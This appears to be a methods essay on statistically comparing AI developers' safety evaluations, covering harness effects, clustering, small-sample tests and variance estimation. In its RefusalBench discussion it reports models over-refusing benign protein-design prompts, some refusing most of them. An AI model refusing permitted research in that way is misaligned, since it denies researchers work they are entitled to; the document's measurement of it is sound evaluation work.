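A model working as an agent acts through software, called a harness or scaffold, that gives it files and tools and passes on its decisions. This software can have a small effect on average but a large effect on particular models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses that six models gave directly and through three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. Yet on one set of questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Splitting the questions removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts. In a separate experiment, changing from multiple-choice to open-ended questions moved some scores by 5 to 20 points, although the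 scoring method changed too.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of compliance with banking rules, shows the same pattern. The five harnesses differed by only 4.8 points when averaged over four models, but one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four in one harness (93.6%) and the least compliant in another (82.1%). The evidence that harness effects differ between models is suggestive (p = 0.07, with 156 cases per combination). *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that the harness affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones, which would make it a particular concern when comparing leading developers.

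*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that comparisons should use one fixed harness and disclose it. It notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a coding test in one harness and 34% in another. A fixed harness is the right choice for comparing models. But a customer choosing between Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT in OpenAI's Codex needs to compare each model with its harness, because the developer supplies both.

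One test can serve both purposes. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) ran Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex. It also ran these models, along with Grok and Gemini models, in a shared harness called Pi. The Pi results compare all four developers' models with the harness held constant. The difference between Claude's results in Claude Code and in Pi estimates the effect of using Anthropic's software instead of Pi.

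Developers may also use a separate filter to block requests before the model answers. BioSecBench-Refusal records these blocks separately from refusals by the model itself. Blocking can also depend on the type of account. OpenAI offers a more permissive service to customers enrolled in its programme for trusted security users. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, came from an organisation that had not enrolled, and OpenAI's filter flagged 43 trials of GPT-5.6 Sol and ended 18 of them. Anthropic's filter ended 38 trials of Claude Opus 5.

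Results should include the filter's effects only when the claim is about the service rather than the model. For this reason, *RefusalBench* (2026) attributes its large provider effect to the access path and not to the model weights. The evaluator can check whether the distinction matters by scoring the results with and without the filter's blocks. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), filters ended only 10 of 13,500 runs, and removing those blocks changed no model's safety rank.

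### Two studies of where the variation lies

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records or replying to a clinic. It ran each model in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each level, all within two weeks in November 2026. One model could not run in one harness without software changes, which left 59 configurations (combinations of model and harness) with 900 runs each, or 53,100 in total. A run failed on safety if it broke any of the task's safety criteria, for example by disclosing a private calendar entry.

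Eleven models ran in all five harnesses, which gives 55 failure rates. Koc and colleagues added up the squared deviations of these rates from their overall average and calculated how much of the total came from models and how much from harnesses. The choice of model accounted for 75.5% and the choice of harness for 4.7%. The remaining 19.8% consists of chance and interactions, where a harness suits some models better than others.

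Some of the interaction has little to do with safety, because a run that left no files failed all its criteria, including the safety ones. Muse Wonder Full had a safety failure rate of 26.0% in Claude Code and between 10.3% and 13.4% in the other four harnesses. In Claude Code, 18.9% of its runs left no files. The gap between Claude Code and Codex was 3.0 points across all runs, but 0.5 points among runs that left files.

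The 75.5% describes models, not the influence of their developers. The 12 models come from six companies. Differences between the companies' averages account for 42% of the squared deviations among the models' failure rates, but assigning the company names at random would give 45% on average (author's calculation). OpenAI's three models had failure rates of 9.4%, 9.7% and 20.6%. The within-company SD, pooled over the companies with more than one model, is about 4.6 percentage points. These results give no sign that failure rates are more similar within companies than between them, although six companies are too few to rule out a developer effect.

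The same data show how much the choice of tier can matter. Anthropic's failure rate exceeds OpenAI's by 2.8 points when the comparison uses each company's most expensive model in the test. The gap is 7.1 points between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which have the same price per token, and 1.8 points between the companies' averages. All three comparisons are defensible, which is a good reason to choose one before seeing the results.

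The second study, from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalyzes AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The study took four models' responses to 36 prompts, dropped three refusals, and treated the remaining 141 prompt-response pairs as items. Three judge models graded every item. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. The interaction between items and judges, meaning disagreement about particular responses, accounted for another 16.7%.

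The percentages in the two studies describe different quantities, so they don't show that judges matter less than models but more than harnesses. ShellBench's percentages are shares of the differences between 55 observed failure rates. A single judge model graded nearly all of its tasks, so differences between judges could not appear. The AILuminate percentages are shares of the uncertainty in one overall average across all four models. Each response belongs to one model, so differences between models are included in the differences between items.

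The AILuminate shares also depend on the size of the test. More items would average out the variation between items but would not change the disagreement between judges, so with four times as many items, the judges' share would rise from 43.8% to over 60% (author's calculation).

### How many models, and how many runs of each

Suppose an evaluator tests m models from one developer, with n runs each, and wants the developer's average failure rate p. Leaving prompt effects aside, the observed rate of model k is

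observed rate = p + bₖ + eₖ

where bₖ is the model's true deviation from the developer's average, with variance ω², and eₖ is the chance error of its n runs, with variance of about p(1 − p)/n. The deviations and errors are independent, so their variances add, and averaging over m models divides the sum by m:

variance of the developer's mean = ω²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn)

Suppose ω = 5 points and p = 10%. In squared percentage points, ω² is 25 and p(1 − p) is 900. Three models with 100 runs each give a variance of 25/3 + 900/300 = 11.3, or a standard error of 3.4 points. Increasing this to 1,000 runs each lowers the standard error only to 2.9 points, because more runs don't reduce the first term. Doubling the number of models to six, with 50 runs each, lowers it more, to 2.7 points, while keeping the total at 300 runs.

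Adding a model may take extra work, such as arranging access and adapting the harness. If this work takes as much of the budget as c runs, the most efficient number of runs per model is √(c × p(1 − p))/ω. In the illustration this equals 6√c, so if c is 25, the evaluator should give each model about 30 runs and use the rest of the budget to test more models. In practice, the evaluator often runs out of models from the developer before running out of budget.

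The ω²/m term disappears if the evaluator has tested every model the developer offers and wants only their average, because only the runs are then sampled. Three models with 100 runs each give a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 3.4. If the developer offers four models and the evaluator tests three chosen at random, the ω²/m term is multiplied by the untested fraction, one quarter, and the standard error is 2.3 points. The full term applies if the claim extends to models that the developer has not yet released.

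The runs also have to be divided among the developers. In the five-developer table, D has 600 runs and E has 15. As an illustration, if E's true rate is 5%, the standard error of its estimated rate is 5.6 percentage points. Moving 100 of D's runs to E would cut that to 2.0 points and raise D's standard error only from 1.08 to 1.18 points.

This planning requires rough estimates of ω and the other sources of variance, which a small pilot test can supply. The AILuminate reanalysis used its estimates to project the standard error and cost of 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three versions of the judging instructions, instead of one of each, would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five versions and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These projections are for the standard error of a single average.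 An evaluator comparing two developers should instead project the standard error of the difference between their averages, since some of the judges' error is common to both.

### Rarely tested developers and missing results

Shared prompts or models can link tests that not every developer took. The simplest method is the Rasch model, which *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes for incomplete tables of results. The Rasch model gives each AI model a level and each prompt a difficulty, both on the logit scale, so an evaluator can estimate the difficulties from one set of AI models and use them for another. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the AI models that answered every part of a benchmark link the parts.

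For example, suppose developer B failed 30 of 500 runs on the original test (6%) and 60 of 500 on a second, harder test (12%). On the logit scale, the second test is harder by 0.76. A new developer, F, took only the second test and failed 5% of its runs. Subtracting 0.76 from F's logit gives an equivalent rate of 2.4% on the original test. Because B's results are uncertain, that rate could range from 1.5% to 3.7% even if F's 5% were exact. Using several developers that took both tests would narrow the range and show whether the second test is harder for everyone by about the same amount, which the method assumes.

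Whole combinations of model and condition may be missing too. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a safety benchmark for agent software, ran four models in three harnesses but ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in only one of them, OpenClaw. Averaging each model over the harnesses it ran in would compare GPT-5.5's OpenClaw results with the four models' averages across all three harnesses. The safe comparison uses only the OpenClaw results. A statistical model could estimate the missing combinations from the four models that ran in every harness, but the large interactions in other studies make that risky.

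What an evaluator can do about missing results depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, all of which *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates for tables of models and prompts:

- Results are missing completely at random if the cause has nothing to do with the model or the prompt, such as a network fault. Ignoring them costs precision but causes no bias.
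- Results are missing at random if their absence depends only on recorded facts, such as the category of prompt. Including those facts in the analysis can correct the bias.
- Results are missing not at random if their absence depends on the unseen result itself, as when a filter blocks the very prompts on which the model would have failed. The data alone cannot correct this.

An evaluator who does not know why some runs have no score can still calculate the lowest and highest possible failure rates. In BioSecBench-Refusal, 4,627 of 5,136 runs produced a score, so about 10% are missing. Suppose a model had 300 runs, of which 270 produced a score and 27 were failures. The failure rate among scored runs is 10%. If none of the 30 missing runs would have failed, the rate is 9%, and if all of them would have, it is 19%. When two developers' ranges overlap, the comparison depends on an assumption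 about the missing runs, and the evaluator should state that assumption.

A developer's decision not to test or publish is a more serious problem. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers report least where bad results could harm their reputation or bring regulatory trouble. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting of outside audits as inconsistent between and within developers. An empty cell in a table of published results is therefore weak evidence about the developer and does not justify assuming an average rate.

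Selective publication can make a developer look much safer than it is. In the illustration with ω = 5 points and a 10% average, suppose a developer tests three models with 100 runs each and publishes only the lowest rate. If the rates are roughly normal, the published figure will average about 5%. More runs per model would not solve the problem, because much of the gap between 5% and 10% comes from real variation between the models.

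Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, similarly tested 27 private variants before the launch of Llama 4, and only the top scorer's result became public, according to an earlier study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites that study and estimates that picking the best of 27 would inflate a rating by 41 points if a single judge model and prompt replaced the voters, and by 7 points if three judge models and five prompts did.

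The best protection is for the evaluator to choose the models and publish the full list before testing, so that the list still includes any model a developer later withholds. Filling gaps in the results with estimates is a poor substitute. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares models that were not chosen at random and includes 13 estimated values, so it sensibly treats its p-values as descriptive and limits its conclusions about groups to the sample.

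### Simulating the test before running it

An evaluator can use simulation to find out what a test can detect before running it. The evaluator first chooses plausible values for the average rate, ω, the variation between prompts and the smallest difference worth detecting. A computer then draws a true rate for each simulated model, generates passes and failures from those rates, and applies the planned analysis. After several thousand repetitions, the share of significant results estimates the test's power, which is its chance of detecting the difference.

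Suppose two developers have average failure rates of 10% and 20%, ω is 5 points for both, and the planned analysis is a t test that treats each model's rate as one observation. This case is simple enough to approximate by hand, and a simulation should give similar answers.

| Design for each developer (illustration) | Runs for both developers | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting the gap |
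|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models, 100 runs each | 600 | 5.0 points | 34% |
| 3 models, 1,000 runs each | 6,000 | 4.2 points | 45% |
| 6 models, 50 runs each | 600 | 4.1 points | 60% |
| 7 models, 100 runs each | 1,400 | 3.3 points | 80% |

With three models per developer, the test would probably miss a doubling of the failure rate, even with 6,000 runs. Few developers have seven comparable models, so an evaluator might have to limit the claim to the current models. The chance of detection also depends heavily on ω. For three models with 100 runs each, it would be 62% if ω were 2 points and 19% if ω were 8, so the simulation is worth repeating with several values of ω.

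An evaluator can estimate the analysis's false alarm rate by simulating two developers with the same true average. Suppose both averages are 10%, ω is again 5 points, and the evaluator pools all the runs of each developer's three models as though they came from one model. The evaluator would then find a significant difference 31% of the time with 100 runs per model and 71% of the time with 1,000 (author's calculation), instead of the intended 5%. The rate rises because the extra runs shrink the calculated standard error far more than the real one.

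Planning of this kind could have shown in advance why the 34-point gap in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* would not be significant. The best model's ten scores had a standard deviation of 21 points, and the worst model's had one of 30. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate among all 190 possible pairs, a gap between two such models must exceed about 43 points to be significant (author's calculation).

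Simulation is most useful when the formulas don't cover the planned design. It can include shared prompts, unequal model line-ups, a developer with 15 runs and no failures, or a filter that blocks a tenth of one company's runs. The evaluator knows the true rates in simulated data, and an analysis that cannot recover them there will not recover them from the real test.

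## Standard errors and tests when there are few developers

The most common mistake in comparing developers is to count every run as separate evidence about them. Suppose an evaluator tests three developers that publish a safety policy and three that don't, with 500 runs per developer, to find out whether those that publish one have lower failure rates.

| Group | Failure rates of its developers | Average |
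|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | 3%, 5%, 6% | 4.7% |
| Do not publish one | 8%, 9%, 13% | 10.0% |

If the evaluator treats all 3,000 runs as independent, the gap of 5.3 points has a standard error of 0.95, a 95% interval from 3.5 to 7.2 points, and a p-value of about 0.00000002. But each developer either has a policy or doesn't, so the test contains only six observations about policies.

With g developers in a group, n runs each and a failure rate p, the variance of the group's average is (τ² + p(1 − p)/n)/g. The naive formula leaves out τ² and gives p(1 − p)/(ng). Dividing the first by the second shows how far the naive variance falls short:

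true variance / naive variance = 1 + nτ²/(p(1 − p))

The ratio of the real standard error to the naive one grows with n, the number of runs per developer. In the illustration, the developers' rates have a within-group variance of 4.7 squared percentage points, whereas chance in the runs alone would produce about 1.3. The standard error of the gap is therefore 1.76 percentage points, nearly twice the naive figure. With 50,000 runs per developer and the same six rates, the naive standard error would fall to 0.09 points, but the real one would still be 1.76.

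The mistake matters only when the claim goes beyond the tested developers, as a claim about the effect of policies does.

### RefusalBench and the choice of cluster

In May 2026, *RefusalBench* measured how often models refuse biological research requests. It calculated the same effect after clustering the data in two different ways. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set describes one protein-design task for three targets: a harmless human protein (benign), a protein from a serious pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (dual-use). The 19 models came from 13 developers, and each model answered every prompt five times. A refusal is not necessarily good or bad, but refusing a benign prompt obstructs legitimate research.

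Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. A logistic regression compared Anthropic's four models with 14 others, adjusting for task type and risk level. It excluded one model that a different set of judges had graded. The odds of refusal were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others.

| Cluster | 95% interval for the odds ratio | Claim that the interval suits |
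|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 14.58–30.34 | These 18 models on new prompts of the same kind |
| Model | 5.70–77.55 | New models from Anthropic compared with new models from elsewhere |

Clustering by prompt accounts for the similarity between answers to the same prompt but treats the models as fixed, while clustering by model accounts for the similarity between one model's answers to different prompts. The standard error on the log-odds scale is 0.19 when clustering by prompt and 0.67 when clustering by model (author's calculation). A mixed model fitted to the same data estimated a variance of 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts, which explains the difference. *RefusalBench* calls the wider interval "the honest answer to the unit-of-analysis question". The wider interval is right for a claim about Anthropic's future models, although a customer choosing among the current 18 could reasonably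 use the narrower one.

Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. Clustering by model treats Anthropic's four models as four independent observations, but three of them are successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 gave different results on only six of 703 matched trials.

The models may also share a filter. Of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals, 99.8% had the reason code for a safety-policy refusal, which the paper cites as evidence that the effect comes from the access path. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scoring rules automatically assign that code to responses blocked by a content filter. A second experiment provides better evidence. Changing the system prompt in four ways moved the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models tested by at most 6.7 points, whereas Amazon's Nova Pro went from 0% to 86.7% when told to refuse if in doubt. If one filter screens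 all four Anthropic models, they are closer to one observation than to four. However, Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of benign prompts, while the other three refused about 33%.

The single odds ratio also hides large differences between levels of risk. The published refusal rates give a ratio of about 5 on benign prompts and 68 on borderline ones (author's calculation). The ratio is infinite on dual-use prompts because Anthropic's models refused every time. The regression assumes the same ratio at all three levels, so its estimate of 21.03 does not describe any of them.

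Neither interval shows whether developers in general differ. The regression compares one company with all the others, although *RefusalBench* concludes from it that "provider identity is the dominant driver of refusal heterogeneity". The paper also found no clustering by organisation among the other 14 models. OpenAI's two models, for example, refused 65.8% and 20.7% of the time. When each developer's models are averaged, Anthropic has the second-highest refusal rate of the 13 developers, at 78.9%, behind Moonshot AI (author's calculation). The results show that Anthropic's service refused far more often than most, but not that a model's developer is usually a good guide to its refusal rate.

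Clustering by developer in the same regression would not solve the problem. The variable for Anthropic fits that company's average exactly, so Anthropic's residuals sum to zero and contribute nothing to the standard error. The software would report an interval based only on the variation among the other companies, omitting any chance variation in Anthropic's own developer effect.

The benchmark's test of jurisdiction has a similar weakness. It compared the benign refusal rates of ten US models with those of six Asian models and found no significant difference (p = 0.393). Four of the ten US models are Anthropic's, so one company has a large influence on the result. If each developer counts once, the US developer has the higher rate in 14.5 of 30 possible US–Asian pairs, counting ties as half (author's calculation). That is almost exactly half, but six US and five Asian developers are too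 few to rule out a substantial difference.

The only European model in the jurisdiction comparison, Mistral Large 3, refused 0.4% of benign prompts. One model gives no information about variation within Europe, so the paper rightly treats this result as purely descriptive. Even if Mistral's rate had been the lowest of all 18 models, a rank test could not have given a one-sided p-value below 1/18, or 0.056.

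### Developer means and degrees of freedom

The simplest valid method reduces the data to one number per developer. The evaluator averages the models within each developer, averages the developers within each group, and divides the gap between groups by a standard error based on how much the developers vary. The confidence interval uses a t distribution with degrees of freedom based on the number of developers. Additional runs affect the result only by making each developer's average more precise.

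For the six developers in the illustration, the standard error is 1.76 points with four degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from 0.4 to 10.2 points and the p-value is 0.04. The method assumes that the developers are independent, that their averages roughly follow a normal distribution, and that both groups have the same spread. If these assumptions hold, the false alarm rate is correct even with two developers per group, but the multiplier is then 4.30 and the interval is usually too wide to be useful. Evaluators also cannot realistically check for normality with so few developers.

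Welch's version of the t test relaxes the third assumption by estimating the spread separately in each group and reducing the degrees of freedom accordingly. In the illustration, the degrees of freedom fall from 4 to 3.2, the interval becomes −0.1 to 10.8 points, and the p-value rises to about 0.05. Six developers are too few to tell whether the groups really have different spreads, so the evaluator should choose the version before seeing the results.

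An evaluator who needs a regression, for example to adjust for model size, can use cluster-robust standard errors. These add up the residuals within each developer before squaring them, which allows for any pattern of correlation among a developer's results. They are too small when there are few developers, because the regression is fitted to the same few developer averages, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors. Multiplying these standard errors by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval makes the problem worse, because 1.96 is also too small when there are few developers.

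The usual correction enlarges each developer's residuals according to how strongly that developer influences the fit, then calculates the degrees of freedom from the design and uses the matching t distribution. For mixed models, the Kenward–Roger correction makes similar adjustments.

The correction depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. *RefusalBench*'s comparison of four models with 14 has about 4.9 degrees of freedom if all models have the same spread, rather than the 16 one might expect from 18 models. Applying that to the published standard error would widen the model-clustered interval for the odds ratio from 5.70–77.55 to about 3.7–118 (author's calculation), which is still clearly above 1. If the smaller group contains only one developer, no correction of this kind works at the developer level, because there is no residual to enlarge.

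The next table shows how severe the problem is for different numbers of developers, split equally between two groups. The false alarm rates assume normally distributed averages with equal spread. Unequal groups or unusual developers would generally make them worse.

| Developers | False alarms from an uncorrected clustered standard error and 1.96 (should be 5%) | Smallest possible p, wild cluster bootstrap | Smallest possible p, permutation |
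|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 18% | 0.031 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 14% | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 8% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

(Author's calculations; all p-values are two-sided.)

### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap, which economists often use when they have few groups, builds its own reference distribution instead of relying on the t distribution. For a comparison of two groups of developers, it works as follows:

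1. Fit the model on the assumption that the groups do not differ, and keep the residuals.
2. For each developer, toss a coin. On heads, leave all of that developer's residuals as they are; on tails, reverse their signs.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted values to create an artificial dataset.
4. Calculate the gap between the groups in that dataset and divide it by its clustered standard error.
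5. Repeat for many sets of coin tosses. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose result is at least as large as the real one, ignoring its sign.

Reversing the signs of all of a developer's residuals together preserves the correlation between its runs. The method assumes that developers are independent and that a deviation above the average is about as likely as an equal deviation below it. Failure rates close to zero can violate the second assumption because they can rise far above the average but fall only slightly below it.

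Six developers allow 2⁶ = 64 sets of coin tosses. In the illustration, only the original data and its mirror image produce a result as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, the smallest possible with six developers. With five, the minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test cannot be significant at the 5% level. The econometrician Matthew Webb proposed replacing each coin toss with a random choice among six multipliers, which gives 7,776 combinations for five developers. This makes smaller p-values possible, but the data still contain only five deviations.

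The bootstrap also needs several developers in each group. Webb and James MacKinnon found in simulations that it is unreliable when only one cluster has the characteristic under study, even if there are many clusters in total. The version described above then almost never rejects the null hypothesis, while the version that keeps the estimated difference in the artificial data rejects it far too often. *RefusalBench*'s comparison of Anthropic with all other developers would have this structure if the data were clustered by developer.

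### Permuting whole developers

A permutation test measures how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise if the group labels had nothing to do with failure rates. The evaluator calculates each developer's average failure rate, reassigns the labels to developers in every possible way, and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. All of a developer's models and runs must keep the same label within each assignment, because shuffling them individually would again treat them as independent.

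The permutation test assumes that the developers are exchangeable if the labels make no difference, but it does not require a normal distribution. Exchangeability is harder to defend when one group has much noisier estimates than the other. If it holds, the false alarm rate is never above the stated level, however few developers there are. However, the p-value cannot be small when there are few ways to assign the labels.

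Six developers can form two labelled groups of three in 20 ways. In the illustration, every developer with a policy has a lower rate than every developer without one, so no other assignment produces a larger gap. Swapping the two groups produces an equally large gap in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, the smallest possible with this split. A one-sided test, chosen in advance, could reach 0.05. With eight developers split four against four, there are 70 assignments and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.029.

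| Analysis of the same six developers | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3,000 independent runs | 0.00000002 |
| Developer means, equal spread | 0.04 |
| Developer means, Welch's version | 0.05 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0.03 |
| Permutation of developers | 0.10 |

The last four results differ because the methods make different assumptions, and six data points are too few to tell which assumptions are right. Running all four and reporting the smallest p-value gives a higher false positive rate than using any single test. For most comparisons, relying on the bootstrap's 0.03 would not be sensible when the permutation test gives 0.10. The t interval on developer means is a good default because it shows how large the gap might be, and the permutation test is a useful check on it.

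Comparing one developer with the rest is harder still. If the evaluator names a developer in advance and that developer has the highest failure rate among 13, the one-sided p-value is 1/13, or 0.077. Any of the 13 could have come first, so the test can't give a smaller value, even if the named developer fails every run and the others never fail. Reaching 0.05 would take 20 developers.

In *RefusalBench*, Anthropic's average was the second highest of 13 developers, which gives a rank-based p-value of 2/13, or 0.15. A t test gives a similar result. On the logit scale, Anthropic is 4.3 above the mean of the other 12 developers, whose standard deviation is 2.8. Treating Anthropic as one more draw from the same distribution gives p = 0.16 (author's calculation). The published p-value for the prompt-clustered odds ratio was about 10⁻⁵⁹, which can also be correct because it tests a different claim.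 Anthropic's tested models certainly refused these prompts more often on average than the other models did, but developers vary so much that one with Anthropic's average is not especially surprising.

The p-value of 1/13 is valid only if the choice of developer did not depend on the results. Some developer always has the highest rate, so an evaluator who picks that developer after seeing the results will get 1/13 every time, even if all 13 developers are identical. A t test has the same problem. Testing each of 13 identical developers against the rest at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive roughly half the time.

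Choosing the outcome after seeing the data can also make a p-value misleadingly small. On dual-use prompts alone, Anthropic ranks first, with 100% against 95.3% for Moonshot AI. Selecting that risk level because Anthropic ranks first there would lower the p-value from 0.15 to 0.077 without adding evidence. An evaluator who notices a suspicious developer in one test should name that developer in advance and then test models it releases later. Running more prompts on the same models would confirm only that those models differ.

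### Few failures within one model

A single model's failure rate is hard to estimate when there are too few prompts or too few failures. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought standard large-sample methods to language model tests. It also covers paired comparisons, power calculations and repeated answers to the same question, according to Dobriban's review, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025). Dobriban notes that Bowyer and colleagues argue for Bayesian intervals for small tests, provided the analyst can specify a suitable prior.

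An exact interval, also known as a Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit follows the same logic in the other direction. The Wilson interval is based on a normal approximation but calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. Its limits are

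(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. When there are no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

For Developer E, with no failures in 15 runs, the upper limit is 20.4% with Wilson and 21.8% with the exact interval. The one-sided exact limit of about 18% from the first section is lower because it puts the whole 5% error on one side. Evaluators can report a one-sided or two-sided limit, but they have to say which. When runs are independent, the exact interval has at least its stated coverage, but it is often wider than necessary. Wilson's coverage is closer to 95% on average but can fall below it for some rates. The exact interval is therefore the more cautious choice for a safety claim based on very few failures.

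Neither interval corrects for clustering. *RefusalBench* includes a separate set of 15 harmful prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. Seven models refused in all 75 trials (five per prompt), and the paper gives a Wilson interval from 95.1% to 100%. If a model's five answers to the same prompt always agree, there are only 15 independent results and the lower limit is 79.6% (author's calculation). The correct lower limit for new prompts is between these two values, probably nearer 79.6%, because these models gave the same result on every trial.

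*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) gives more specific advice for small tests. It introduces evalstats, a free software package that chooses its methods based on simulations with 15 to 100 test items. For pass/fail results, the package uses the Wilson interval for one model and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two models on the same prompts. It reports no statistics below 15 items, so E is right at the limit.

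The Bonett–Price interval uses only the prompts on which the two models disagree, and it adds one imaginary prompt in each direction. As an illustration, suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts once each. On eight prompts only the first model fails, and on two only the second does. The adjusted shares are 9/102 and 3/102, a difference of 5.9 points. The standard error is

√((9/102 + 3/102 − (6/102)²)/102) = 3.3 points

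and the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 12.4 points. The test that evalstats pairs with it, McNemar's test with a mid-p correction, asks whether an 8–2 split is surprising if each direction is equally likely. It counts only half the probability of the observed split, which makes it less conservative than the exact test, and here it gives p = 0.065.

In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for paired data. On paired pass/fail results, none of the bootstrap intervals that resample test items reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. In one demonstration with real data, which compared eight versions of a prompt on the same 20-item test, the most common kind of bootstrap interval contained the true difference between two versions only 88% of the time. These findings concern ordinary bootstraps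 of test items and don't apply directly to the wild cluster bootstrap of developers, but they are a good reason not to assume that resampling corrects for a small sample.

These intervals assume that the failures were labelled correctly. If a language model judged the responses, its bias adds an error that no standard error includes. In Arawjo's pass/fail simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect agreement with human graders, still led to false positives about 37% of the time when the bias was strong.

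The package's remedy is prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the responses, and the evaluator uses the judge's average error on that sample to correct its average over the whole test. If N responses have judge scores and m of them also have human labels, the combined data are worth about

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the humans' scores. With 50 human labels, 1,000 responses and ρ² = 0.4, that comes to 81 labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. For a comparison of developers, each model needs its own random sample of labels, because Zhang's results show that a judge's strictness can affect one company's models much more than another's.

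### Infinite estimates and Firth's correction

With fixed developer effects, E's estimate on the logit scale is minus infinity, but many programs stop after a set number of steps and print a large negative number with a very large standard error. An evaluator could mistake this for a real but imprecise estimate.

*RefusalBench* reports that Anthropic's models refused all 60 times when given benign prompts about improving a protein's stability. It therefore lists the odds ratio between these prompts and those about predicting protein structure as not estimable. For the main comparison, it also ran the regression without the dual-use prompts, all of which Anthropic's models had refused. The odds ratio fell from 21.03 to 12.91, with a model-clustered interval from 3.43 to 48.64. Excluding the dual-use prompts avoids an infinite ratio but discards the prompts on which Anthropic's models were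 most consistent.

Firth's correction keeps all the data and makes the estimates finite. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the parameters β that maximise the log-likelihood, ℓ(β). Firth's version maximises

ℓ(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

where |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine the parameters. This term falls without limit as a failure rate approaches 0% or 100%, so it pulls the estimate back from infinity. When the model contains only one parameter per developer, the correction is the same as adding half a failure and half a success to each developer's results.

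E's estimate becomes 0.5/16, or 3.1%, and the corrected likelihood gives a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 19% (author's calculation). A's corrected rate is also 3.1%, but that figure comes almost entirely from its data, 12 failures in 400 runs, while E's comes from the added half failure. With 30 runs and no failures, E's estimate would have been 1.6%.

In the protein-stability comparison, Firth's correction would give an odds ratio of roughly 1,000 (author's calculation), but this figure depends heavily on the added half, and the 60 refusals came from only three prompts. It is safe to conclude only that the ratio is large. Firth's correction also does not adjust for clustering, so the evaluator still has to account for repeated prompts and for models from the same developer. Partial pooling uses information from the other developers instead of adding a fixed half failure.

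## Estimating how much developers differ

Partial pooling needs an estimate of τ, the standard deviation of developers' true averages, because τ determines how much the other developers' results should count in each developer's estimate. The standard deviation of the observed averages is usually larger than τ. Even if all developers had the same true average, their observed averages would differ because each is based on a limited number of runs and models.

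In the five-developer table, A to D have observed rates of 3%, 6%, 4% and 7.5%. These rates have a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points and a variance of 4.06 squared points. Chance variation in the runs contributes about 1.23 of that variance, which is the average of the four squared standard errors. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 2.83, or a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If each developer supplied only one model, this remainder reflects both τ and ω, the within-developer SD.

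### The moment estimate

Suppose an evaluator tests J developers with K models each. Let yⱼₖ be the observed failure rate of developer j's model k, ȳⱼ the developer's average and ȳ the average of all developers. The calculation uses two mean squares:

between developers: B = K × Σ(ȳⱼ − ȳ)² / (J − 1)

within developers: W = ΣΣ(yⱼₖ − ȳⱼ)² / (J(K − 1))

W measures how much models from the same developer differ. Over many repetitions of the test it averages ω² + v, where v is the chance variance of one model's observed rate. The average of K models has a variance of τ² + (ω² + v)/K, and B multiplies this by K, so B averages Kτ² + ω² + v. Subtracting W removes everything except Kτ², which gives the estimate

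τ² ≈ (B − W) / K

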